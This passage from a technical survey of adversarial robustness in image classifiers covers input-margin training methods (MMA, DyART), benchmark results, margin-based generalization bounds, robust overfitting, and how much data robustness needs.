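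The toy classifier shows why the gradient must be computed at the nearest boundary point rather than at the original input. For the point $(0.4, 0.45)$, the nearest boundary point in $\ell_\infty$ is $(0.257, 0.307)$. The formula correctly gives $0.257/7 = 0.037$ as the rate at which the distance increases with the first weight. The same calculation at the original point gives $0.4/7 = 0.057$, which is too high because it includes the increase in the logit margin but not the margin's faster fall as the input moves toward the boundary.

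### MMA training

Ding and colleagues built their method, Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, on this result. The ideal objective adds up the shortfall of each correctly classified image's input margin below a target $d_{\max}$, plus an ordinary classification loss for the images that the network gets wrong. In practice, each training step works like this:

1. Separate the batch into correctly and incorrectly classified images.
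2. For each correct image, run PGD at the distance recorded for that image the last time it came up.
3. Search along the straight line from the image through the PGD result for the point where the prediction changes. Repeated halving finds it quickly. Record the new distance.
4. If that distance is below $d_{\max}$, add the boundary point to the training batch with the image's true label.
5. Update the weights using cross-entropy on the boundary points, with two thirds of the weight, and on the unmodified images, with one third. Misclassified images count in full, without any perturbation.

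Each image therefore gets its own radius, which grows as the boundary moves away from it. As with other attacks, the recorded distances are upper bounds on the true distances. The last step includes unmodified images because without them the loss became so flat around the images that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

Ding and colleagues used the minimum-norm attack DDN to track the $\ell_2$ distances of 500 CIFAR-10 training images from the boundary. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images were within 0.05 of the boundary under PGD training, compared with 20.4% under MMA. PGD training had also pushed some other images further from the boundary than its training radius. This pattern is expected from the analysis of fixed radii.

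The comparison somewhat favours MMA, because the PGD network was trained at a radius of 2.5, five times the usual $\ell_2$ test radius of 0.5. A smaller radius would have exceeded the distance to the boundary for fewer images. The shares presumably also include misclassified images, whose input margin Ding and colleagues define as zero.

The $\ell_\infty$ results at several radii show the trade-offs. All figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images:

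| Training method | Unmodified | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 85.1 | 67.7 | 46.5 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| PGD at 16/255 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 46.1 | 22.7 | 7.0 |
| MMA, target 12/255 | 88.6 | 68.0 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| MMA, target 32/255 | 84.4 | 64.8 | 47.2 | 18.9 | 4.8 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 71.0 | 52.9 | 18.2 | 3.6 |

MMA is much less sensitive to its target margin than PGD training is to its radius. Hardly any image can have an input margin of 32/255, but the network trained with MMA at that target was about as accurate on unmodified images as the one trained with PGD at 8/255, and more accurate against perturbations of size 16/255. PGD training at 16/255 was even more robust at large radii but lost 16 percentage points of accuracy on unmodified images.

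Later attacks lowered the measured robustness of MMA. Its 47.18% at 8/255 already came from many PGD runs per image, including attacks transferred from other networks, and a gradient-free attack on 100 images had found nothing that PGD missed. But *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists the same network at 41.44%. It lists TRADES at 53.08%, almost the same as Ding and colleagues' 52.92%. So the earlier attacks had overstated the robustness of MMA in particular, perhaps because its flatter loss still hindered PGD.

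RobustBench also lists the MMA network as considerably smaller than the TRADES one, so the direct comparison is unfair. Xu and colleagues later used both methods to train the same larger architecture, and the gap remained.

MMA comes closer to its competitors in $\ell_2$. Its robust accuracy on RobustBench at a radius of 0.5 is 66.1%, compared with 69.2% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

### Which way does the boundary move?

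Xu and colleagues measured how an adversarial training step changes individual input margins. If $\theta'(t)$ is the rate at which training changes the weights, the boundary moves away from an image at the speed

$$s(x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\,\phi(\hat{x})\cdot\theta'(t)}{\|\nabla_x\phi(\hat{x})\|_q}$$

A negative speed means the boundary is approaching. The denominator accounts for the boundary moving faster where the logit margin is flat, because the same change in the margin shifts the point where it reaches zero farther there.

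Xu and colleagues computed how fast the boundary moves relative to each image in one batch of CIFAR-10 during one step of PGD training at 8/255, using FAB to find the nearest boundary points. They did this for an ordinary network with no robust accuracy and for a partly robust one. Among images less than 8/255 from the boundary, the boundary was moving closer to 28.8% of them in the ordinary network and 29.4% in the partly robust one, even though the training step was computed on those same images. They call this "conflicting dynamics".

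The toy training step shows how this can happen. A class 2 point at $(0.2, 0.1)$ starts 0.143 from the boundary, the same distance as the class 1 point. The update that moved the boundary away from the class 1 point cut the class 2 point's distance to 0.073. If both points were in the batch, they would pull the boundary in opposite directions.

A single step can't show how much harm this does, because an image that loses distance in one step may regain it in the next. Adversarial training does increase most distances by the end.

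### DyART

Xu and colleagues' method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), applies gradient descent to a cost that depends on the input margin $R$:

$$h(R) = \begin{cases}\frac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha R} & \text{if } R < r_0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The penalty falls as the distance to the boundary grows, and it falls fastest at small distances, so an image near the boundary should influence the update more than one further away. Images further than $r_0$ from the boundary have no influence through the penalty. The full loss is the cross-entropy on unmodified images plus $\lambda$ times the average penalty.

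With the settings that Xu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the exponential curve gives images near the boundary only slightly more influence than those at the cut-off. The influence of an image at distance $R$ from the boundary is proportional to $e^{-\alpha R}$. With $\alpha = 3$ and a cut-off of $r_0 = 16/255 \approx 0.063$, it drops from 1 at the boundary to 0.83 at the cut-off. The cut-off matters more, since it leaves out the images that are already far away.

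Finding the nearest boundary point for every image in every step would be too slow, because FAB has to linearize the boundary with every rival class. DyART therefore uses a smoothed logit margin:

$$\Phi(x) = f_y(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{j\neq y}e^{\beta f_j(x)}$$

It is zero on a single "soft" boundary, and the computation per search step no longer grows with the number of classes. The soft boundary is never further from the image than the real one, so the distance to it is a lower bound on the input margin. With ten classes and $\beta = 5$, the logit margin on the soft boundary is at most $\ln(9)/5 = 0.44$. The method only works on correctly classified images, so it begins with ten passes of ordinary training.

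In the single-step test on the ordinary network, DyART reduced the share of images losing distance from 29.2% to 15.3%, among those within 4/255 of the boundary. Xu and colleagues then trained the same architecture with each method and tested the results with AutoAttack:

| Training method | Unmodified | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at a fixed radius | 85.7 | 79.1 | 71.2 | 53.2 | 32.9 | 16.1 |
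| TRADES | 82.9 | 77.7 | 70.7 | 54.3 | 36.7 | 21.6 |
| MMA | 83.2 | 74.2 | 64.4 | 44.0 | 26.5 | 13.8 |
| DyART | 85.6 | 79.2 | 71.7 | 54.7 | 35.7 | 20.8 |

MMA was worse than PGD training at every radius, which contradicts Ding and colleagues' report that it had an advantage at larger radii. DyART was about as accurate as PGD training on unmodified images and more robust, especially at 12/255 and 16/255. It beat TRADES by only 0.4 points at 8/255, and TRADES did slightly better at the two largest radii. On Tiny-ImageNet, DyART had the highest accuracy at every radius, with 18.0% at 8/255 compared with 16.5% for PGD training.

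These gains are modest. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the logit margins of both DyART and MMA networks are unusually poor at ranking images by their distance to the boundary.

### The first-order large-margin loss

Before either method, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) had tried to enlarge input margins without searching for the boundary at all. They penalized any shortfall of the first-order distance estimate below a target $\gamma$:

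$$\max\left(0,\; \gamma - \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{\|\nabla_x f_y(x) - \nabla_x f_j(x)\|_q}\right)$$

They also applied it at hidden layers, measuring distances between internal features instead of images. They treated the denominator as a constant in each training step because differentiating it would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation.

This shortcut removes much of the loss's penalty on a steep slope, because the update raises the logit gap at the image as if the gap's slope would stay the same. For the toy classifier at $(0.1, 0.675)$, the logit margin is 1 and the $\ell_\infty$ distance is 0.1429, ignoring limits on pixel values. Raising the first weight from 3 to 3.1 increases the logit margin to 1.01 but reduces the distance to 0.1423. With the denominator held constant, this change would still lower the loss.

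Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, compared a simplified version of this loss with DyART. They trained VGG-16, a fairly small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and added parts of DyART to the simple loss. Then they tested each version at 8/255 with AutoAttack and with APGD-CE, the version of PGD that follows the gradient of cross-entropy. For each method, the table gives the network that did best under APGD-CE:

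| Training method | Unmodified | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.2% | 0% | 0% |
| First-order loss | 87.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| First-order loss after a period of ordinary training | 86.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| The same with the exponential cost, $\lambda = 25$ | 85.2% | 26.8% | 0% |
| The same with the exponential cost, $\lambda = 1000$ | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.13% |
| Simple loss with distances from FAB | 85.2% | 5.4% | 0% |
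| DyART | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

The best variant of the simple loss looks much more robust than DyART under APGD-CE alone, but its robust accuracy drops from 49.3% to 0.13% under AutoAttack. A gap this large is a strong sign of gradient masking. The likely cause is inflated logit margins, which stop APGD-CE but not the other attacks in AutoAttack. The simple loss may still have moved the boundary a little farther away, since a test at 8/255 doesn't show whether the distance is 1/255 or 6/255.

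Brooks and colleagues conclude that computing the margin's gradient accurately matters more than estimating the margin accurately. This agrees with the toy example and with the finding that measuring distances with FAB didn't help when the gradient was wrong. The evidence is indirect, though, because none of the variants combined all of DyART's other components.

They also conclude that penalizing small margins more heavily is very beneficial. Their results don't support this well, because the exponential cost made no improvement at $\lambda = 25$, and the increase at $\lambda = 1000$ could come from giving the margin term 40 times as much weight.

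### What does adversarial training maximize in the long run?

Ordinary training of a linear classifier converges to the boundary with the largest $\ell_2$ distance from the nearest training point. Adversarial training has an implicit bias of its own. Feng and Paudice study $\ell_\infty$ attacks on a linear classifier without a constant term, and prove that gradient descent converges to the direction $w$ that solves

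$$\max_{\|w\|_2 = 1}\; \min_i\; \big(y_i\, w\cdot x_i - \varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)$$

Geometrically, each training point becomes a box containing every allowed perturbation, and training maximizes the $\ell_2$ distance from the boundary to the nearest box. This result requires that a linear classifier can separate the boxes.

In one example, two points of the same class are at $(0.5, 0.25)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the boundary must pass through the origin. Ordinary training converges to the weight direction $(2, 1)$, which puts the nearest point 0.559 from the boundary in $\ell_2$ and 0.417 in $\ell_\infty$. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the lower left corner of the $\ell_\infty$ perturbation box around that point is at $(0.25, 0)$, so adversarial training converges to $(1, 0)$. Both distances become 0.5, an increase in $\ell_\infty$ but a decrease in $\ell_2$.

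Adversarial training has therefore increased the $\ell_\infty$ distance to the largest value possible here and reduced the $\ell_2$ distance. With a very small radius, the solution is close to the ordinary one. As the radius approaches the largest that any linear classifier can withstand, only directions with nearly the largest $\ell_\infty$ distance still separate the boxes.

A 2020 proof needed step sizes that shrank exponentially with the square root of the number of dimensions. Feng and Paudice's result holds for any constant step size, but convergence is very slow. In the two-point example, the error in the direction approaches $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, which is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.15 after a billion. They also cite work from 2025 in which other optimization methods approach the robust maximum margin faster, though that analysis doesn't cover $\ell_\infty$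 attacks.

Large steps can make the loss decrease faster in ordinary training, but they don't bring the same benefit in adversarial training. For any radius and any number of steps, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the adversarial loss is still above a fixed amount after that many steps. Their experiments with neural networks examine the curvature of the loss as the weights change, not distances to the boundary, so they don't show that a deep network finds a similar maximum.

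### The best current results

The largest improvements in robust accuracy have come from more data and bigger networks, trained with objectives that still use a fixed radius. RobustBench lists several CIFAR-10 networks that one 2021 project trained on generated images. Their robust accuracy at 8/255 rises with size, from 56.7% for a small residual network to 60.7%, 64.2% and 64.6% for successively larger ones. In another project, extra training images raised the robust accuracy of a large network from 57.1% to 65.9%. By comparison, switching from PGD training to DyART on a fixed architecture gained 1.5 points.

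The highest CIFAR-10 figure in RobustBench is 73.71%, from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They measured how robustness depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of generated images, then used the resulting scaling laws to decide how to allocate their compute. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed their network as the leader.

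*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks a different model as the most robust on CIFAR-10. This is MeanSparse, which modifies an already trained network and reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists it at 73.10%, probably because of a stronger attack, since RobustBench aims to report the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated. Even these networks are about 6 points less accurate on unmodified images than the best ordinary ones.

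DyART compares fairly well with these methods. When Xu and colleagues added generated images, its robust accuracy rose to 63.89%, with 93.69% accuracy on unmodified images. Wang and colleagues (2023) also used generated images, and their network with the same architecture reached 67.31% robust accuracy but a slightly lower 92.44% on unmodified images. The two projects may have used different amounts of data, so the comparison doesn't show which objective is better. No one seems to have tried DyART at the scale of the record networks.

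On ImageNet, where the usual radius is 4/255, the top entry in RobustBench is a Swin-L network, a large transformer for images, with a robust accuracy of 59.68%. Another Swin-L network is second at 59.56%, and several other entries started from it. This second network was trained with the standard fixed-radius method. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that the training used three-step PGD for 300 passes through the data, with strong image augmentation.

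*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that small changes to the network also had a significant effect on robustness, most notably replacing the first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutions. A giant vision transformer that isn't listed on RobustBench, trained adversarially on a web-scale image collection, exceeded the earlier ImageNet record for robust accuracy by 11.4 points, which would put it at about 71%.

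Bartoldson and colleagues predict from their scaling laws that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and that scaling alone would be an impractical way to get much beyond their own result. From a small test with people, they estimated that human accuracy on attacked images also levels off near 90%. Some changes within 8/255 alter an image so much that its original label no longer fits, so the decision boundary should lie within that distance of those images.

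## Why do generalization bounds based on output margins say little about robustness?

A generalization bound is a proved upper limit on test error, computed from training performance and a measure of the network's complexity. The best-known bounds for deep networks use logit margins on the training set. These bounds limit how often a network misclassifies new inputs, but robustness depends on how far each input is from the nearest misclassified input. Misclassified inputs can be extremely rare and still lie close to almost every input.

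### The spectrally normalized margin bound

Large networks can fit training labels chosen at random. A bound based only on which labels a network could fit therefore can't distinguish a network that has learned something from one that has memorized noise. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound that uses the trained network's weights and margins instead. Suppose that $N$ training inputs and the test inputs come independently from the same source. With probability at least $1-\tau$, every network and every threshold $\gamma > 0$ satisfy

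$$\Pr[\text{error}] \;\le\; \hat R_\gamma + \tilde O\left(\frac{\|X\|_2\, R}{\gamma N}\ln W + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{N}}\right)$$

Here $\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of training inputs whose logit margin is at most $\gamma$. To get $\|X\|_2$, one adds up the squared lengths of all the training inputs and takes the square root. $W$ is the largest number of values in any layer, and $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. $R$ is the spectral complexity of the network:

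$$R = \Big(\prod_i \rho_i s_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i (m_i/s_i)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}$$

For layer $i$, $s_i$ is the spectral norm of the weight matrix and $\rho_i$ is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function, so the first factor is the layer-by-layer bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The second factor corrects for the size of the weight matrices. In it, $m_i$ is the distance between the weight matrix and a fixed reference matrix, computed by adding up the lengths of the rows of their difference, one row for each unit in the layer. The reference matrix can be zero, as for AlexNet, or the identity, as for a residual network, and a network close to its reference counts as simpler.

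Raising $\gamma$ shrinks the complexity term but counts more training inputs as failures. When the reference matrices are zero, multiplying all the logits by ten does not change this trade-off, because the margins and $R$ both grow tenfold.

The proof keeps the training inputs fixed and replaces the infinite set of possible networks with a finite list, chosen so that every network gives nearly the same scores on those inputs as some network on the list. With a margin of $\gamma$, the small difference in scores doesn't change the prediction. A smaller $\gamma$ requires a closer match and therefore a longer list, which weakens the bound. So the logit margin protects a prediction on a fixed input when a similar network replaces the original one.

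### What normalized margins reveal

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with random labels. The raw logit margins of the two networks had similar distributions, although a network trained on random labels does no better than chance on new images. When they divided each margin by $R\|X\|_2/N$, the random-label margins became clearly smaller. The normalized margins also stabilized during training, even though the weights kept growing.

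Normalized margins were also much larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and they were about as small on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10 with random labels. This is good evidence that normalized margins track how hard it is to generalize.

Bartlett and colleagues also connect margins to adversarial examples, describing the margin as the distance an input must move before its label changes. A logit margin does not generally measure that distance. As evidence, they report that uniform noise at scale 0.15 changed 5.86% of predictions for the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the smallest margins, but 0.04% for images with large margins. Logit margins therefore help predict resistance to random noise, which is a poor guide to how well a network resists worst-case perturbations.

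### Rare errors can be close to everything

Suppose we rule a sheet of paper with lines 0.01 mm thick and 1 mm apart, and the ink marks the inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The ink covers only 1% of the paper, so the classifier is 99% accurate, but every input is within half a millimetre of an error.

In a space with many dimensions, this can happen even when all the errors are in one solid block, whereas in two dimensions they would have to be spread out. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, showed this with an artificial task in 500 dimensions. The network has to decide whether each input lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3. Checking whether the input's length exceeds 1.15 would solve the task perfectly.

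A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points only along their own sphere, so that the correct answer never changed, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit for every possible classifier on this task. If it misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

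$$\frac{\Psi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Psi^{-1}$ is the same inverse normal function as in randomized smoothing. With $n = 500$, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to about 0.10. An error rate of one in ten million raises the limit only to 0.23. The limit is this low because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever point we call the pole. Even a single cap around the pole has to extend almost to the equator to cover 1% of the surface.

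The limit disappears if the error rate is exactly zero. Gilmer and colleagues reached a perfect boundary with a network of quadratic units and unlimited training data. With a million training points, the same architecture made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was wrong along most of the 500 axes. When they started training from a perfect boundary, the average loss kept falling, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

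### Errors in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied a similar argument to real images. Take a correctly classified image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. If the network misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the copies are within

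$$-\sigma\,\Psi^{-1}(\mu)$$

of an error in $\ell_2$. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality and holds for every classifier. The limit is exact when a flat boundary separates the errors from everything else. Any other arrangement of the same share of errors brings the median copy at least as close.

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\mu = 1\%$, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the noise has a length of about $0.1\sqrt{3{,}072} = 5.5$. If one noisy copy in a hundred is misclassified, a typical noisy copy is therefore more than 20 times closer to an error than to the original image. In three dimensions, the noise would have a length of only 0.17, and a distance of 0.23 would not seem small by comparison.

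This theorem covers only the noisy copies. For the original image, the formula gives the exact distance only if the classifier is linear. Ford and colleagues tested real networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that most test images were close to the linear prediction. One exception was a photograph of a panda, for which the rate at which noise produced the label "miniature poodle" predicted a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at a chosen class found an error at 0.189, but an attack that allowed any wrong class found one at 0.024.

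These results give only an upper limit on the distance, so a low error rate makes a large distance possible but doesn't guarantee it. Even making it possible requires far lower error rates than a generalization bound can establish. With noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, the median noisy copy can be 0.5 from the nearest error only if the error rate is below about three in ten million. With 50,000 training images and 99% confidence, the last term in Bartlett and colleagues' bound is about 2%, using the constants from their proof, and reducing the network's complexity cannot bring the bound below that.

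### Do images meet the assumptions?

The sphere theorem requires inputs spread evenly over a sphere, and Ford and colleagues' theorem requires Gaussian noise. Nobody knows the distribution of natural images well enough to prove a similar result for them. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that such theorems usually concern toy distributions, and they try to get closer to real data by making a comparison with the Gaussian limit.

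Geometry may not force images to lie close to the decision boundary. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, argue that distributions with no robust classifier may not explain why people can usually still recognize attacked images. Small distances are avoidable for data in tight, well-separated clusters, where a network with one thresholded unit per cluster can be both accurate and robust.

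The case against using error bounds as evidence of robustness doesn't depend on this dispute. It requires only that accurate networks can misclassify inputs close to ones they classify correctly, and ordinary image networks do. Paiton and colleagues measured an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that was over 95% accurate, yet almost every image they tested was within 0.25 of the boundary. Even a perfectly tight bound on the network's test error would not have ruled out such small distances.

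### Doesn't the normalized margin imply a distance?

The normalized margin implies a certified radius for each training input, because it already contains a Lipschitz bound, the first factor of $R$. But for ordinary networks this radius is tiny. In the earlier example with six layers, spectral norms of 5 and a logit margin of 10, it was 0.00045.

The same network shows what happens with more data. If the reference matrices are zero, each of the six terms in the second factor of $R$ is at least 1, so $R$ is at least $5^6 \times 6^{3/2} \approx 230{,}000$. A uniform mid-grey image of CIFAR-10's size has a length of about 28, and if every training image has that length, $\|X\|_2/N = 28/\sqrt N$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the complexity term is then at least

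$$\frac{28}{\sqrt N}\times\frac{230{,}000}{10} \approx \frac{640{,}000}{\sqrt N}$$

With 50,000 training images, this bound is almost 2,900, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. With about 40 trillion images, it could fall to 10%, but the guaranteed distance would still be 0.00045 because it doesn't depend on the number of training images.

The reply is partly right for small datasets. If the complexity term for a six-layer network were 10% with only 50,000 of these images, the certified radius would be at least 13 for every training image with a margin above $\gamma$. That is more than fifty times the distance at which ordinary CIFAR-10 networks change their predictions. A useful bound of this form would therefore imply far more robustness than ordinary networks have, so they can't have such a bound with a dataset this small. With 50 million images, a complexity term of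 10% guarantees a radius of only 0.41, and the guaranteed radius shrinks further as the dataset grows.

These calculations hold the weights fixed, but training on more data changes them. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, reports that the weight norms in such bounds grow with the size of the training set, so the bounds can get worse with more data. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) describes settings where no bound of this general type is informative, however carefully one restricts the set of networks.

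Fitting noisy labels also makes a function steeper. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) builds on a proof that a function whose training error is below the noise level of the labels must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order $N^{1/n}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $n$ is the number of input values. The paper derives the same order from the complexity of the worst-case loss. But with 3,072 input values, a thousand times more data raises $N^{1/n}$ by only about 0.2%.

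### What would a bound on robust error need?

A bound on robust error has to use the lowest logit margin anywhere within the allowed radius of each training input. An image with a logit margin of 10 counts as a success in the ordinary bound, even if its margin falls to −2 within that radius. It has to count as a failure in a robust bound. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, Yin and colleagues give

$$\Pr[\text{an attack succeeds}] \le \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\phi(x_i+\delta)\le\gamma\Big] + 2\tilde{\mathcal R} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2N}}$$

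The first term is the share of training inputs whose worst-case margin is at most $\gamma$. It is hard to compute for a deep network because an attack may miss the lowest margin and so underestimate the share. For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues use a computable lower bound on the worst-case margin, which makes the guarantee valid but looser.

$\tilde{\mathcal R}$ is the adversarial Rademacher complexity. Ordinary Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can match random signs assigned to the training inputs. The adversarial version does the same with each network's worst-case loss within the radius. For networks whose spectral norms have a product of at most $r$, Yin and colleagues prove that the complexity of the worst-case margins is at least

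$$c\,r\left(\frac{\|X\|_2}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac nN}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant. The second term grows with the square root of the number of input values. In a linear classifier, the reason is easy to see. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can lower the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, and $\|w\|_1$ can be as large as $\sqrt n\,\|w\|_2$. If training limits $\|w\|_1$ directly, the extra dependence on dimension disappears. In their MNIST experiments with linear classifiers, penalizing $\|w\|_1$ reduced the gap between robust training and test error.

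The dependence on dimension has a fairly small effect for images. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the largest allowed change has an $\ell_2$ length of $\varepsilon\sqrt n = 1.74$. A mid-grey image has a length of 28, so the second term adds only about 6% to the first. The result is also a lower bound on a measure of complexity and doesn't bound the robust error of any trained network.

For several years, the upper bounds for deep networks were much worse than this, with extra factors that grew with the width of the network or the dimension of the input. They were hard to improve because the worst-case input moves whenever the weights change, so a finite list of networks chosen for fixed inputs no longer works. Xiao, Sun and colleagues solved this in *Bridging the Gap* (2024) with a list that works for every input within the allowed radius at once. Their upper bound matches the first version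 of Bartlett and colleagues' bound, except that it uses the largest length of an attacked input instead of the length of the original. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks this adds at most $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, the same quantity as in the lower bound.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that standard and robust generalization have nearly the same complexity, but that doesn't explain why robust networks generalize so much worse in practice. Yin and colleagues cite an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with about 96% accuracy on attacked training images and only 47% on attacked test images. Two upper bounds can be nearly equal despite such a gap if both are far above the actual errors.

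A newer bound replaces the worst-case margin with an estimate based on local sensitivity. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, study classifiers of financial text under attack by paraphrase. One language model turns the text into a list of numbers $z(x)$, which a linear classifier labels as $+1$ or $-1$. A second model judges whether a paraphrase stays close enough in meaning. For a label $y$ and a limit $\eta$ on the change in meaning, their adjusted margin is

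$$y\,(w\cdot z(x) + b) - \eta\sqrt{w^\top S(x)\,w}$$

The matrix $S(x)$ describes how far small changes in wording can move $z(x)$ in each direction. If two sentences both score 3 in favour of the right class, but the penalty is 1 for the first and 4 for the second, only the first has a positive adjusted margin. The bound limits the share of new texts with an adjusted margin of zero or less. It adds the share of training texts with adjusted margins below a chosen threshold to a complexity term that shrinks as the training set grows.

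This is the right kind of margin for a robustness guarantee, but the guarantee covers only a linearized model of paraphrasing. Like the first-order estimate for images, the guarantee can fail when sensitivity changes between the input and the boundary. Its distances are differences in meaning, measured with a particular language model, so they can't be compared with pixel distances.

### Robust overfitting

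Large input margins on the training set don't guarantee large input margins on new data either. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust accuracy throughout adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after they first lowered the learning rate. It had fallen to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept improving. The same thing happened on other datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers:

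| Dataset | Norm and radius | Best robust test accuracy | Robust test accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

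So training was still moving the boundary away from training images while more test images came within the radius of it. This differs from ordinary training, where test performance usually keeps improving or levels off. Mickisch and colleagues found that distances in their ordinary networks were similar on training and test images, but small on both.

The best accuracies are slightly optimistic because Rice and colleagues picked them using the test set. In practice, early stopping uses a separate validation set, and they still avoided most of the decline when they stopped training this way.

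Early stopping alone brought plain PGD training level with TRADES on CIFAR-10, with robust errors of 43.2% and 43.4%. TRADES overfits in the same way. When Rice and colleagues reproduced it, its robust error rose from a best of 44.1% to 50.6% by the end of training.

Weight penalties, several kinds of data augmentation and networks of different sizes each worked no better on their own than early stopping. Of the methods tried, only adding unlabelled images gave better results, and only at some points during training.

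### How much data does robustness need?

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a training set can be large enough for high accuracy but too small for robustness. In their model, the two classes are Gaussian clouds centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The classifier's weights are the average of the training inputs, after flipping the signs of those from the class centred at $-\theta$.

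For example, suppose there are 10,000 input values, every entry of $\theta$ is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A single training example gives weights that are mostly noise. This noise largely cancels out when the classifier adds up all the values, so its accuracy is still above 99.9%. But an attacker can push every value in the most harmful direction, which makes the errors in the weights add up.

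| Training examples | Accuracy | Average $\ell_\infty$ input margin | Robust accuracy at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 99.9% | 0.25 | almost 0% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 0.86 | almost 100% |

The best possible weights, equal to $\theta$, would give an average margin of 1. The extra 24 examples hardly change the accuracy but more than triple the input margin.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that when the noise is of order $n^{1/4}$, one training example is enough for 99% accuracy, but robustness at a fixed radius $\varepsilon$ requires about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt n$ examples, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. With fewer examples, no learning algorithm can do much better than 50% robust accuracy on average, whatever kind of classifier it produces.

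The result depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs whose values are all 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of 1 and −1 needs only one, because rounding removes any small perturbation. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding step made it much easier to train robust networks on them. This may be why researchers achieved robustness on MNIST much sooner than on CIFAR-10.

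*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) shows that a larger training set can reduce a robust model's accuracy on unmodified inputs, and cites a proof that it can also widen the gap between robust and standard models.

On CIFAR-10, later progress fits the prediction that robustness needs more data. The best published robust accuracy was 47% when Schmidt and colleagues wrote in 2018, and the leading network on RobustBench now exceeds 73%. Larger networks and better training account for some of the increase, but the clearest evidence for the effect of data is the large network on RobustBench that gained almost nine points from extra training images.

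## Do networks with larger input margins have better test accuracy?

Networks with larger input margins have better test accuracy only in some comparisons. When researchers vary the width of a network and little else, wider networks tend to have both larger input margins and better test accuracy. When networks also differ in other training settings, the average input margin predicts accuracy poorly. Adversarial training enlarges input margins but usually makes a network less accurate on unmodified images.

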